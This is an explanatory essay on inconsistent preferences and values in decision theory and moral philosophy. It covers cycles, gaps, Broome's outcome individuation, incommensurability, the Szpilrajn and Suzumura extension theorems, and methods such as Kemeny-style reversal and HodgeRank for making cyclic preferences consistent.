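# Intransitive preferences and inconsistent values: whether values can always be made consistent

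## What it means for preferences or values to be inconsistent

A person who prefers apples to pears and also prefers pears to apples seems to have the simplest kind of inconsistent preferences. Philosophers and economists use small cases like this to model the larger problem of conflicting values. A mother may hold that every child's life matters equally and also that her own children come first, and feel sure of both. Can she always make such values consistent, or must she sometimes give one up? Decision theory (the study of rational choice), moral philosophy and psychology all bear on the question. Much of the answer depends on what "inconsistent" means, because people use the word for several conditions with quite different consequences.

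### Preferences, ties, gaps and orderings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, made by someone between two things. A person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when she ranks A above B with no tie. Standard theory defines ≻ so that if apples ≻ pears, then it is false that pears ≻ apples. By that definition, nobody can strictly prefer apples to pears and also pears to apples. Someone who claims to is either wrong about herself or using "prefer" in a looser sense.

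She might also rank neither fruit above the other, either because she considers them equally good (a tie) or because she has no ranking of them at all, not even as equals (a gap). Adding a grape to the apple helps to tell the two apart. If the fruits were tied, she should now prefer the apple and grape to the pear, but if there was a gap, she may still be unable to rank them. Fruit is the proverbial example of a gap. Walasek and Brown (2023) point out that English speakers refuse to compare apples with oranges, and that speakers of other languages make the same point with pears, potatoes or bananas. They add that these things share features, such as sweetness and weight, so the proverb may exaggerate.

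A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, she also prefers apples to pears. The full principle also applies to indifference, where it can fail even if her strict preferences don't form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference one grain makes is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains.

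A ranking that is transitive and has no gaps is an ordering. Given an ordering of a few fruits, we can give each one a number so that a preferred fruit always has a higher number. This assignment is a utility function. For someone who prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 1, since only their order matters. A person whose preferences are circular has no utility function, because each fruit in the circle would need a higher number than the next, and therefore a higher number than itself.

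Preferences can be consistent even when no standard utility function represents them. Suppose someone always prefers the mixture with more apple juice, and compares the pear juice only when two mixtures contain the same amount of apple juice. She can rank any two mixtures, and her rankings never contradict each other. Yet the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents preferences of this type, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* records.

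### Four conditions that people confuse

The plainest inconsistency is a contradiction, such as preferring apples to pears and also not preferring apples to pears. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, explains the problem by asking what a person would do. Suppose she has decided to buy a suit and has also decided not to buy it. No course of action fits both decisions, so consistency isn't one more consideration for her to weigh against the price and the cut. She will either buy the suit or not, even if she says she doesn't mind being inconsistent.

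Suppose someone strictly prefers apples to pears and also pears to apples. This two-way preference is contradictory only if we also assume that strict preference runs one way. Without that assumption, she has two rankings, and so two answers when someone offers her an apple or a pear. One pattern of behavior does fit both rankings, which is to keep swapping the fruit she is holding for the other kind. That would be odd but possible, and an observer might reasonably wonder whether she has two opposed preferences or a single taste for change.

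Preferences can also form a cycle of three or more options. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. She has a definite preference between any two of the fruits. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes cycles from contradictions, since a cycle still describes a policy for choosing within each pair. But when all three fruits are available, whichever she takes, there is another she prefers. A trader could also charge her a little for each swap around the cycle, which is the idea of a money pump.

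The cycle leads to a contradiction only if we assume transitivity. Her preferences for apples over oranges and oranges over pears then imply that she prefers apples to pears, which contradicts her preference for pears over apples. But transitivity is a substantial principle, and some philosophers reject it. A person with cyclic preferences could therefore defend them by rejecting transitivity, which would not help someone who had plainly contradicted herself.

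Finally, a gap in her preferences doesn't conflict with anything. If she likes apples better than any other fruit in the bowl, she can choose well without ever having compared the oranges with the pears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by how they might close. Some close in only one way once she has tasted or thought a little more. Others could close in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which, and some may not close at all. People often talk about gaps as if they were conflicts, perhaps because both feel like being unable to decide.

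### How consistent parts make a cycle

Preferences can form a cycle even when each of the rankings behind them is consistent. Suppose a shopper judges fruit by taste, price and how long it keeps, and has a complete and transitive ranking on each.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Apples | Oranges | Pears |
| Price | Oranges | Pears | Apples |
| Keeping | Pears | Apples | Oranges |

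A shopper compares apples, oranges and pears on taste, price and how long they keep. Between any two fruits, she prefers the one that wins on most criteria. Apples beat oranges on taste and keeping, oranges beat pears on taste and price, and pears beat apples on price and keeping. She therefore prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, although her ranking on each criterion is not circular.

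This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, with criteria in place of voters. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, gives a version with apples, bananas and cherries. He cites Kenneth May, who discussed majority rule among one person's criteria in 1954, and Susan Hurley, who discussed it for ethical values in 1985. He uses the example to argue against the idea that cycles arise only if a thing's value depends on what it is compared with. The values in it stay fixed, and the cycle comes from the rule for combining them.

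Majority rule is crude, as Muñoz himself says, because it counts wins and ignores margins. He gives an example in which apples are worth 10 to Alan, 0 to Betty and 1 to Chico, bananas are worth 5, 2 and 0 to them, and cherries 0, 1 and 2. Adding up the values ranks apples first with 11, bananas second with 7 and cherries last with 3. Majority rule instead produces a cycle, because Alan and Chico prefer apples to bananas, Alan and Betty prefer bananas to cherries, and Betty and Chico prefer cherries to apples. The cycle would remain even if Alan's love of apples were a million times stronger. On reflection, few people would combine their moral values by majority rule.

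Muñoz retells a less crude example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was shopping for a fireplace. Temkin thought the better of two fireplaces was worth an extra $300 for a little more comfort, and that the cheaper one was worth its $800 compared with having none. But $1,100 seemed too much to spend on fireside comfort, so he also preferred no fireplace to the better one, which completed the cycle. He let comfort outweigh a small difference in cost but not a large one. This is much closer to how people really deliberate, which makes the cycle harder to dismiss as an artefact of a silly voting rule. Muñoz leaves open whether one could defend a rule of this sort as a principle of value.

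### The same conditions in morals

The standard moral example of a contradiction descends from the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child. As Carlsmith sets it out, it consists of three claims, all of them attractive at first sight:

- One must not leave a child to drown close by just to keep an expensive suit from being ruined.
- One may spend money on a suit, even though giving the same sum away would save a child far off.
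- Morally, the two cases are alike.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three cannot be true. If the cases do not differ morally, a duty to give up the suit for the nearby child implies a duty to give it up for the distant one, which contradicts the second claim. Each way of resolving the inconsistency has a drawback. One can accept that one may let the nearby child drown, accept that buying the suit is wrong, or find a difference between the cases that justifies treating them differently, though distance alone seems a poor candidate.

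Carlsmith describes the same conflict in terms of action. A person may plan to blame people who leave a nearby child to drown, not to blame people who buy suits, and to treat the two groups alike. She can't do all three, even if she cares little about philosophy.

The natural moral example of a two-way preference is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn in wartime between joining the resistance and staying at home to look after his ageing mother. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao treats the two duties as equally strong and supposes that the student might judge both that he should join and that he should not. On this reading his judgements contradict each other, so he believes something that cannot be true. One could equally describe the same predicament by saying that he has reasons on each side but no overall ranking, which is a gap rather than a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia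 of Philosophy notes that moral philosophers usually discuss unresolvable gaps under the related heading of moral dilemmas.

Other gaps are easier to recognise. A person may be unable to say whether the deaths of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend, or whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The best-known moral cycle comes from population ethics and consists of three comparisons between possible populations, each plausible on its own.

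### Where fruit is a poor model

The fruit cases show that judgements can conflict even when each is acceptable on its own, and which further principle, such as transitivity, makes a set of preferences impossible rather than merely strange. Neither point depends on the subject being fruit. The shopper with three criteria fairly represents someone who weighs fairness against loyalty and kindness.

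The model fits moral judgements less well than preferences, because moral judgements need justification and nobody has to justify liking apples. Zhao quotes an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped. The match does nothing to justify the principle. By contrast, a shopper who found that she only ever liked green apples would not need to justify that preference.

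Kagan concludes that one should reject any moral distinction that no deeper distinction explains. Zhao thinks this goes too far, since most people accept some unexplained distinctions even on reflection, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Zhao seems right. Moral judgements may not need an endless chain of reasons, but they need more reasons than tastes do, and a person can lose a moral judgement by discovering that she can offer no reasons for it.

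Examples about fruit also make changes of mind look more harmless than they are in morals. *Consistencies as meta preferences* describes a viewer whose favourite film varies with her mood. She would like more control over her moods but does not want to get rid of the changes. According to the essay, whether she is inconsistent depends on what she wants her own preferences to be like. That is plausible for films, and for someone who likes apples in the morning and pears at night. It is less plausible for a judge who is merciful in the morning and harsh at night, because being happy to be that way would hardly excuse him.

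Unlike a fruit ranking, which covers only the fruits on the list, a moral principle applies to cases its holder has never thought about, so she can hold two incompatible principles for years without noticing.

### Moral truth, and where values come from

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths for our judgements to match, and anti-realists deny this. For a realist, at least one of the three drowning-child claims must be false, because reality contains no contradictions. An anti-realist has to find some other fault with holding all three.

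Authors draw the line between moral realism and anti-realism in different places. Zhao counts anyone who believes in moral truths in a demanding sense as a realist, even if those truths depend on human minds. Carlsmith's anti-realists include people who think moral truth is whatever they would conclude at the end of reflection, but Zhao's broad definition would seem to count them as realists. A narrower realism has recent defenders. In *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) attributes to the philosopher Timothy Williamson the view that moral and other normative talk often expresses mind-independent truths, many of which people know. Clarke-Doane replies that even this knowledge would not settle what to do.

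Values need not be consistent, whether they were invented or evolved. Invented values are ones that people made, as they make laws, and could amend. They can conflict, just as legislatures pass laws that conflict. Evolved values rest on dispositions that people inherited. On one such account, humans have distinct mental systems for helping kin, trading favours and cooperating in groups, and each system produces intuitions suited to its own task. These intuitions may well conflict when a friend and a brother need help on the same afternoon.

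Values could, however, be defined in a way that guarantees consistency. If the shopper scores each fruit on taste, price and how well it keeps, and ranks the fruits by their weighted totals, her preferences cannot form a cycle. But she still has to choose the scores and weights, and her old conflict may return when she decides how much taste should count.

Philosophers and decision theorists have taken four broad views of a person's conflicting values. The first is that the inconsistency lies only in the description, and a fuller account of her options will remove it. The second is that she can always construct consistent values from the ones she has. The third is that some sets of values cannot be reconciled, so she must give up something she cares about. The fourth is that she may keep her values even though they are inconsistent.

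## The view that the inconsistency lies in the description

If someone prefers apples to pears at breakfast and pears to apples at dinner, her preferences are consistent when we describe them with the times included. Similarly, a woman may keep travelling between three cities because she lives in one, works in another and spends her weekends in the third. An observer who recorded only her journeys would mistakenly think her preferences were circular.

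On the most hopeful view of inconsistent values, most apparent cycles arise because someone has described a person's options too crudely, and the person does have a sensible ranking.

### Options that depend on what was turned down

The missing detail is sometimes the alternative that the person rejected. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host puts out two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one her guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he takes the small one to be polite. His choices form a cycle, yet there is nothing wrong with them, because taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host the small one, but not if it leaves her an orange.

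The best-known case comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks that staying at home would then be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't worry him in the same way, as Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains, since Maurice regards that choice as cultured. With three options, his preferences are a cycle:

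home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Staying at home after turning down the mountains, however, is a different option for Maurice from staying at home after turning down Rome. If we split "home" in two, the cycle becomes a line:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

This is a strong case because the extra detail, cowardice, mattered to Maurice before anybody accused him of inconsistency, and the three-option list left it out. Many moral choices are similar, since what an act shows about a person often depends on what else he could have done.

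*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) gives a less flattering example. A man prefers a selfish option to either of two donations when only one is available. One donation is safer than the selfish option and the other is riskier. He can refuse the risky donation and blame his caution, or refuse the safe one and claim a taste for risk. When both are available, neither excuse works, because a cautious man would make the safe donation and a bold man the risky one, so he may donate. His choices are consistent, though not admirable, if the description of each option includes what choosing it would reveal about him.

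### The objection that transitivity forbids nothing

If we may split options whenever we like, we can remove every cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can claim that A is really two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". She then ranks the first above B, B above C, and C above the second, which is not a cycle. She can do this without citing cowardice, politeness or any other reason to distinguish the two. But if every set of preferences can be described as transitive, the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out. Broome himself asked "Where will it all end?" when he raised this objection.

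Filipović gives the example of Herb, who is buying shares in a car company and wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates the idea of Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault and of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. Treating Fiat as two different options, depending on the alternative, makes Herb as consistent as Maurice, even though his likes and dislikes have nothing to do with returns.

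Broome uses the objection against followers of David Hume. Hume thought that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. Moderate Humeans accept that no single preference is irrational, but think that a combination of preferences can be. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because if no single preference is irrational, Herb may prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Fiat-next-to-Volkswagen, and a Humean has no grounds for criticising his cycle.

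The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position by asking what else Maurice must prefer. Maurice's new ranking commits him to preferring home without cowardice to mountaineering. If he would still choose mountaineering even when staying home involved no cowardice, his preferences form a cycle even under the finer description, so transitivity does rule out some combinations of preferences.

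But Maurice can never face this choice, because staying at home is cowardly again as soon as mountaineering is available. This is a difficulty on the definition Broome (1999) adopts in *Ethics out of Economics*, which is common among economists and says that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she had the choice. Dreier thinks that Maurice can find out what he prefers by imagining the choice. Perhaps he can, but Herb can do the same, and as Filipović points out, Herb might sincerely report that he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen. He would then pass the test even though his choices are still circular.

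Mamou raises the opposite objection to Dreier with Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and would rather be in the mountains than at home. She also prefers Rome to the mountains, but gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer any version of home to mountaineering, so she fails Maurice's test, though she seems just as reasonable. This problem looks fixable, since in her case the option to split is Rome. Mamou anticipates this fix and objects that people would then have to check many impossible choices before they could call themselves rational.

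### Broome's reply and the values it needs

Broome answers by limiting the splitting. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a variant in which people may split options freely but must be indifferent between the parts unless it is rational to care about the difference. Either way, Maurice may split "home" if staying there after refusing the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes the option worse. Herb may not split "Fiat", because the name of the other company doesn't affect Fiat's return.

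Broome openly brings values in this way. He argues against the Humeans that rationality must include some principles about what it is reasonable to care about. The drawback is that consistency can no longer serve as a neutral test of someone's values. To judge whether Maurice is consistent, we first have to decide whether it is cowardly to decline a dangerous holiday, and whether such cowardice is bad. Filipović adds that a person could have the same preferences for the same reasons in two different settings and be rational in only one of them.

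He also shows that the rule can be hard to apply. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real thing. Whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse option seems to depend on whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind it, which is what we were supposed to use the rule to decide. If silliness counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't. Filipović suspects that Broome would not count silliness, but he isn't sure, and he takes his own uncertainty as evidence for his complaint.

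Filipović and Mamou draw opposite lessons. Filipović would give up the splitting and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. Mamou thinks that decision theory starts only once someone has supplied a description containing everything the person cares about, and that choosing the description is a job for a separate theory. On this view, Maurice can't claim that the list of three options and the list of four are both complete. This is tidy, but it leaves Herb's case to the separate theory, which will need some account of what is worth caring about.

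Broome's rule seems less troublesome for moral conflicts than for holidays, because people already expect moral distinctions to have reasons behind them. In the drowning child example, anyone can remove the contradiction by writing the distance into the description, so that leaving a nearby child to die and leaving a distant child to die become different kinds of act. Broome's rule allows this only if distance is a difference worth caring about, which moral philosophers were already debating.

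The rule also gives a plausible verdict on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou describes. They asked people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, most preferred the one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. As Mamou says, these answers are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome. Few people would claim, on reflection, to care about the wording as well as the lives, though one could insist that the outcomes are different.

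A full description may not even be possible. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum considers a woman who prefers apples to pears. If she says she meant fresh apples, he can offer her a choice between a fresh but dry, low-quality apple and a succulent pear. Tenenbaum thinks that however she refines her preference, someone can find a case in which she would reverse it. This needn't trouble her when she is choosing fruit, because she only has to describe the fruit in front of her. It is more of a problem for moral principles, which are supposed to cover cases that nobody has described yet.

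### Preferences about one's own preferences

Broome looks outside the person for a standard of what is worth caring about, while Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about the viewer whose favourite film changes with her mood, looks for one within the person. He considers someone who wants a certain amount of company in an average week, so she seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. We could treat the variation as a mistake and decide that she either wants company or doesn't. We could accept it as what she wants, since caring about a weekly average is coherent. Or we could say she wants company only as a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people, and would do without it if she could get that feeling another way.

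Each of these readings makes her consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which is right, yet they would lead to very different lives. If we treated every variation as a mistake, she would have few preferences left. If we accepted every variation, each passing mood would count as one of her values. If we treated everything as a means, she might end up with a few pleasant feelings and no friends. Armstrong concludes that we have to choose between the readings using her preferences about her own preferences. We call some of her wants errors only after we know which ones she would like to keep.

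If Maurice is ashamed of how much he minds looking like a coward, then by his own standards the trip to the mountains is the mistake, and he should stay at home. If he is proud of minding, he was never inconsistent. Filipović argues that any standard based on a person's own interests will be too permissive, because whatever moves her to choose will also count as relevant. This is partly answered by the fact that people are often moved by things they wish did not move them. Armstrong's standard still doesn't help with Herb if he is happy with his hatreds. It also doesn't help the mother who believes that every child matters equally and that her own come first, since she may be glad to hold both values.

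### Conflicts that are really gaps

An apparent conflict of values may also be a gap in a person's ranking of options that someone has mistaken for a cycle or a two-way preference. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, who would be equally successful in both. If she leans towards law on Monday and music on Tuesday, her friends may think her inconsistent. Raz would say that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

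The evidence for this is the small-improvement argument, which works like the grape added to the apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out in general form, and for the two careers it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay, say, is better than the original legal career.
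3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

The extra pay would settle the choice if the two original careers were equally good. It doesn't, so they are not.

The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds in such cases, but she thinks the options can still be compared. In her example, Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and their work was too different for them to be exactly equal, so she says they are "on a par". To show that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The worst sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and one small change in a single respect could hardly make two artists incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*,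 is unconvinced. The argument reminds him of the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, and he suspects that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable".

Vagueness is also a problem for the small-improvement argument. Perhaps one career is better, or they are equal, but the word "better" is too imprecise to settle which. Broome defends this view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. In *John Broome* (2023), an annotated list of his publications, he compares it to finding two colours where neither seems redder than the other, but they don't seem equally red either. He admits there that neither of his two general arguments is conclusive, though he has another about "better" in particular. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that the view explains most of what is puzzling about these cases, while Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and vagueness*,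 doubts that vagueness rules out real gaps. Whoever is right, the preferences of the person choosing a career don't form a cycle, and she may be able to fill the gap later without giving up any of them.

Rabinowicz also defines parity in a way that fits two-way preferences well. Two things are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, though not both at once. Someone who says that she prefers apples to pears and pears to apples may have noticed that either preference would be reasonable, and then reported both as her own. Rabinowicz reserves "incomparable" for pairs where it would be irrational to prefer either one or to be indifferent. A person facing such a pair cannot balance the reasons on each side, and if she has to choose, she does so with the conflict unresolved.

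Her choices alone may not show whether she has a gap or a cycle. Suppose she prefers an apple with a grape to a plain apple, but can't rank either against a pear. She might swap the apple and grape for the pear, and later swap the pear for a plain apple. Rabinowicz notes that trades like these can leave her with something she likes less than what she started with, and that cyclic preferences could produce the same trades. Some apparent cycles may also be noise, if people choose differently from one occasion to the next.

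We can test a moral conflict by slightly improving one of the options. Sartre's student could learn that a neighbour will look in on his mother once a week and still not know whether to join the resistance, which suggests a gap in the ranking. The choice between the pyramids and the panda also suggests a gap if saving one more small pyramid would not settle it. The philosopher David Wiggins separates ordinary conflicts, in which two values have no general rate of exchange, from tragic ones, in which even the particular case has no correct ranking. Most clashes between honesty and kindness are probably ordinary. People have no formula for trading one against the other, but they can usually tell when a white lie is harmless.

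The drowning-child case fails this test. Someone who holds all three claims is sure that the nearby child matters more than the suit and sure that she may buy the suit, so she doesn't lack a ranking. Larry Temkin's fireplace case is similar, because he had a definite preference within every pair. He could break the cycle by discovering that he hadn't really ranked one of the pairs, but nothing guarantees that he would.

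For most of the mother's life, the inconsistency in her values might be a matter of description, if she treats all children equally when she votes and puts her own first when she cooks dinner. But if she sits on a hospital committee with one bed left and has to choose between her own child and another who is slightly sicker, she may feel equally certain that the sicker child should have the bed and that she should give it to her own. Whether she describes herself as a mother or as a member of the committee, she can give the bed to only one of them.

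## The view that consistent values can always be constructed

The mother on the hospital committee cannot remove her conflict by describing it differently, but she could settle it by adopting a rule. Under the rule, the sicker child gets the bed whenever she sits on the committee, and her own children come first everywhere else. If there are no moral truths, it is hard to see how the rule could be mistaken. Similarly, a legislature can resolve a conflict between two laws by passing a third that determines which prevails.

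On this view, inconsistent values are just values that people haven't finished making. People who make their own values may stipulate an ordering, and they needn't do so arbitrarily, because they can use procedures that derive one from the preferences they already hold. The mother can therefore have consistent values if she wants them. Whether having made her values gives her a reason to want them consistent is a separate question.

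She could become consistent just by stipulating that she ranks outcomes alphabetically, or that she is indifferent between all of them. But as the pseudonymous writer niplav remarks in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, it would make little sense to replace someone's preferences with indifference to everything. It is more useful to ask whether she can become consistent and still keep most of what she cares about. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when this is possible.

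### Filling the gaps

Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges and has never compared pears with either. She can rank pears first, last or in between and still prefer apples to oranges. The resulting ranking is an extension, meaning an ordering that keeps all her existing preferences and ties and fills in the gaps.

The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that this works in general:

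By Szpilrajn's theorem, if a person's strict preferences are transitive and no two options are each preferred to the other, then all the options can be ranked without ties in a way that preserves all of those preferences.

If a person's preferences are transitive and she has finitely many options, she can rank them by repeatedly choosing an option to which she prefers none of the others remaining and placing it next in the ranking. Such an option always exists. Otherwise she could keep moving from each option to one she prefers, and because the list is finite, she would eventually return to an option she had already left. By transitivity, she would then prefer that option to itself, which is impossible.

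With infinitely many options, the proof fills one gap at a time. Suppose she has no ranking of apples and pears, and she adds a preference for apples. This creates a cycle only if a chain of preferences already ranked pears above apples. But then transitivity would have given her a preference for pears, and there would have been no gap. So she can fill any single gap, in either direction. To fill infinitely many, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption in set theory that one can make infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

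Szpilrajn assumed that the preferences were transitive. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition under which preferences that may not be transitive can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking. A ≿ B means that a person either prefers A to B or considers them tied.

**Suzumura's theorem.** A person's preferences have an extension if and only if they contain no chain x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ with xₙ ≻ x₁.

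One direction is easy to prove. Suppose she has such a chain, say apples ≿ oranges ≿ pears, together with pears ≻ apples. An extension must keep the first two comparisons, so by transitivity it ranks apples at least as high as pears. It must also keep her strict preference for pears over apples, so it ranks apples below pears. No ordering can do both. The same argument works for a chain of any length.

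To prove the other direction, we first add every comparison that follows from her preferences by transitivity. If no chain of her preferences that returns to its starting option includes a strict preference, this step never overturns a strict preference. We can then rank the remaining pairs as Szpilrajn did. Caradonna and Chambers (2023) prove a more general theorem, which includes this result as a special case, in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*.

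The condition covers ties as well as preferences, so it also catches people who have no cycle of strict preferences. The coffee drinker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is indifferent between any two cups that differ by one grain of sugar, but she prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, which completes a cycle. If she wants an ordering, she must either give up that preference or insist that some single grain she can't taste makes the coffee worse.

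Gaps in someone's preferences, then, never prevent a consistent ordering by themselves. If Sartre's student has not ranked joining the resistance against staying with his mother, he can adopt either ranking without giving up any preference he already has. But someone who has a strict cycle, or who prefers each of two options to the other, can reach a consistent ordering only by dropping a preference. This leaves the weaker claim that there is always a good way to choose which preference to drop.

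### Removing a cycle

Suppose a person's preferences form a cycle but differ in strength. She prefers apples to oranges with strength 3, oranges to pears with strength 2, and pears to apples with strength 1.

The obvious remedy is to reverse her weakest preference (strength 1). She then ranks apples first, oranges second and pears third. Reversing her preference for oranges over pears (strength 2) would give pears, apples, oranges. Reversing her strongest preference (strength 3) would give oranges, pears, apples. The other three possible orders each reverse two of her preferences, with combined strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Voting theorists use the same idea to combine ballots and call it Kemeny's rule.

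Another method spreads the damage. In Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, it goes by the name of HodgeRank. It was built for ranking films and online sellers from incomplete ratings, but the same mathematics applies when the "voters" are one person's criteria. We look for scores *a*, *o* and *p* for the three fruits whose differences match her preferences as closely as possible, by making this sum as small as we can:

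(*a* − *o* − 3)² + (*o* − *p* − 2)² + (*p* − *a* − 1)²

When someone has compared every pair and all the comparisons count equally, the best score for each fruit is its average margin, counting a margin of zero against itself:

- Apples: (3 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3
- Oranges: (−3 + 2 + 0) / 3 = −1/3
- Pears: (−2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = −1/3

Apples come first again, but oranges and pears now tie, although she preferred oranges by 2. The two methods give different results because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If we kept her first two preferences at full strength, apples would be 5 points above pears, but she had put them 1 point below. That error of 6 would add 36 to the sum of squared errors. The scores above are off by only 2 on each of the three comparisons, so their sum is 12.

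The errors are useful too. They split each of her preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that doesn't.

| Preference | Strength | Rankable part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples over oranges | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Oranges over pears | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pears over apples | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The rankable parts are the differences between the scores, so they add up to zero around the loop, just as the climbs and descents cancel on a walk that ends where it began. The circular part is the same on every step, so it doesn't cancel. If we square the numbers and add them, her preferences total 14, of which 2 is rankable and 12 is circular. There is a best ranking, but it accounts for only a seventh of that total.

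Jiang and colleagues use the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When it is large, they think a reasonable overall ranking may not exist. They also warn that cycles need not be errors and can occur in one person who judges by several criteria. They therefore don't believe that their method will find a good ordering for everybody.

The split can also show where the inconsistency is. They imagine a crowd of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur only within small groups of similar items, and the ranking between groups is reliable. Many people's morals are probably like this. Someone may rank lateness, gossip and tactlessness in a cycle but have no doubt that torture is worse than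 all three.

If she hasn't compared some pairs of options, though, her preferences could pass every small check and still contain a large cycle. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle of comparisons is consistent but a loop through all six is not. This couldn't happen if she had compared every pair. Many pairs of moral principles have never been compared, so testing principles two or three at a time may miss a conflict.

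### When the strengths are equal

If each preference in the cycle has a strength of 1, the least-squares scores are all zero, so the three fruits tie and her preferences are entirely circular. Under the other method, reversing any one of the three preferences is an equally large change, which leaves three equally good orders: apples, oranges, pears; oranges, pears, apples; and pears, apples, oranges. The shopper who compared fruits on taste, price and how long they keep is in this position if she counts criteria, since each preference wins by two criteria to one. She can choose an order at random, but nothing in her preferences makes it better than the other two.

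Opposite preferences of equal strength are an even worse problem for these methods. If someone prefers apples to pears by 1 and pears to apples by 1, the two fruits get equal scores, and either order reverses one preference of strength 1. Neither method ranks the fruit. Calling the result a tie would attribute indifference to the person, which is a definite attitude they may not have. The mother, for example, doesn't feel indifferent about who should get the bed, because she feels certain of both of her conflicting preferences.

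Unequal strengths avoid these deadlocks, but the outcome can depend on how we measure the strengths. In Muñoz's example of Alan, Betty and Chico, the group's preference is entirely circular if we count how many people hold each preference, but has no circular part if we add up how much each person values the fruit. Jiang and colleagues list four common ways to measure an average preference (score differences, ratios, counts of wins and odds), but don't claim that any of them is the correct one.

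The measurements are also easy to manipulate. In a longer essay on the same problem, niplav describes three voters whose scores give options *a*, *b* and *c* a HodgeRank score of zero each. When the first voter widens the gap between *a* and *b* and adds a very low score for *c*, the results become 1, 0 and −1, which is the order that voter wanted. A single person could do the same with her own criteria. If she already suspects which answer she would like, she will find it natural to rate the considerations for it as strong.

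### What the methods preserve

niplav compares HodgeRank with a version of minimal reversal that ignores strengths. It represents preferences as arrows between options, and looks for the rankings that one can reach by adding or deleting the fewest arrows. The comparison comes out roughly as follows.

| Property | Fewest changes | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences as they are | Yes | Yes |
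| Practical with many options | No | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | Often not | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| Keeps each consistent part in at least one answer | No | No |
| Keeps a group that is wholly above the rest on top | Yes | Probably |

The second row reflects a result in computer science. Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Computing the least-squares scores only requires solving a set of linear equations.

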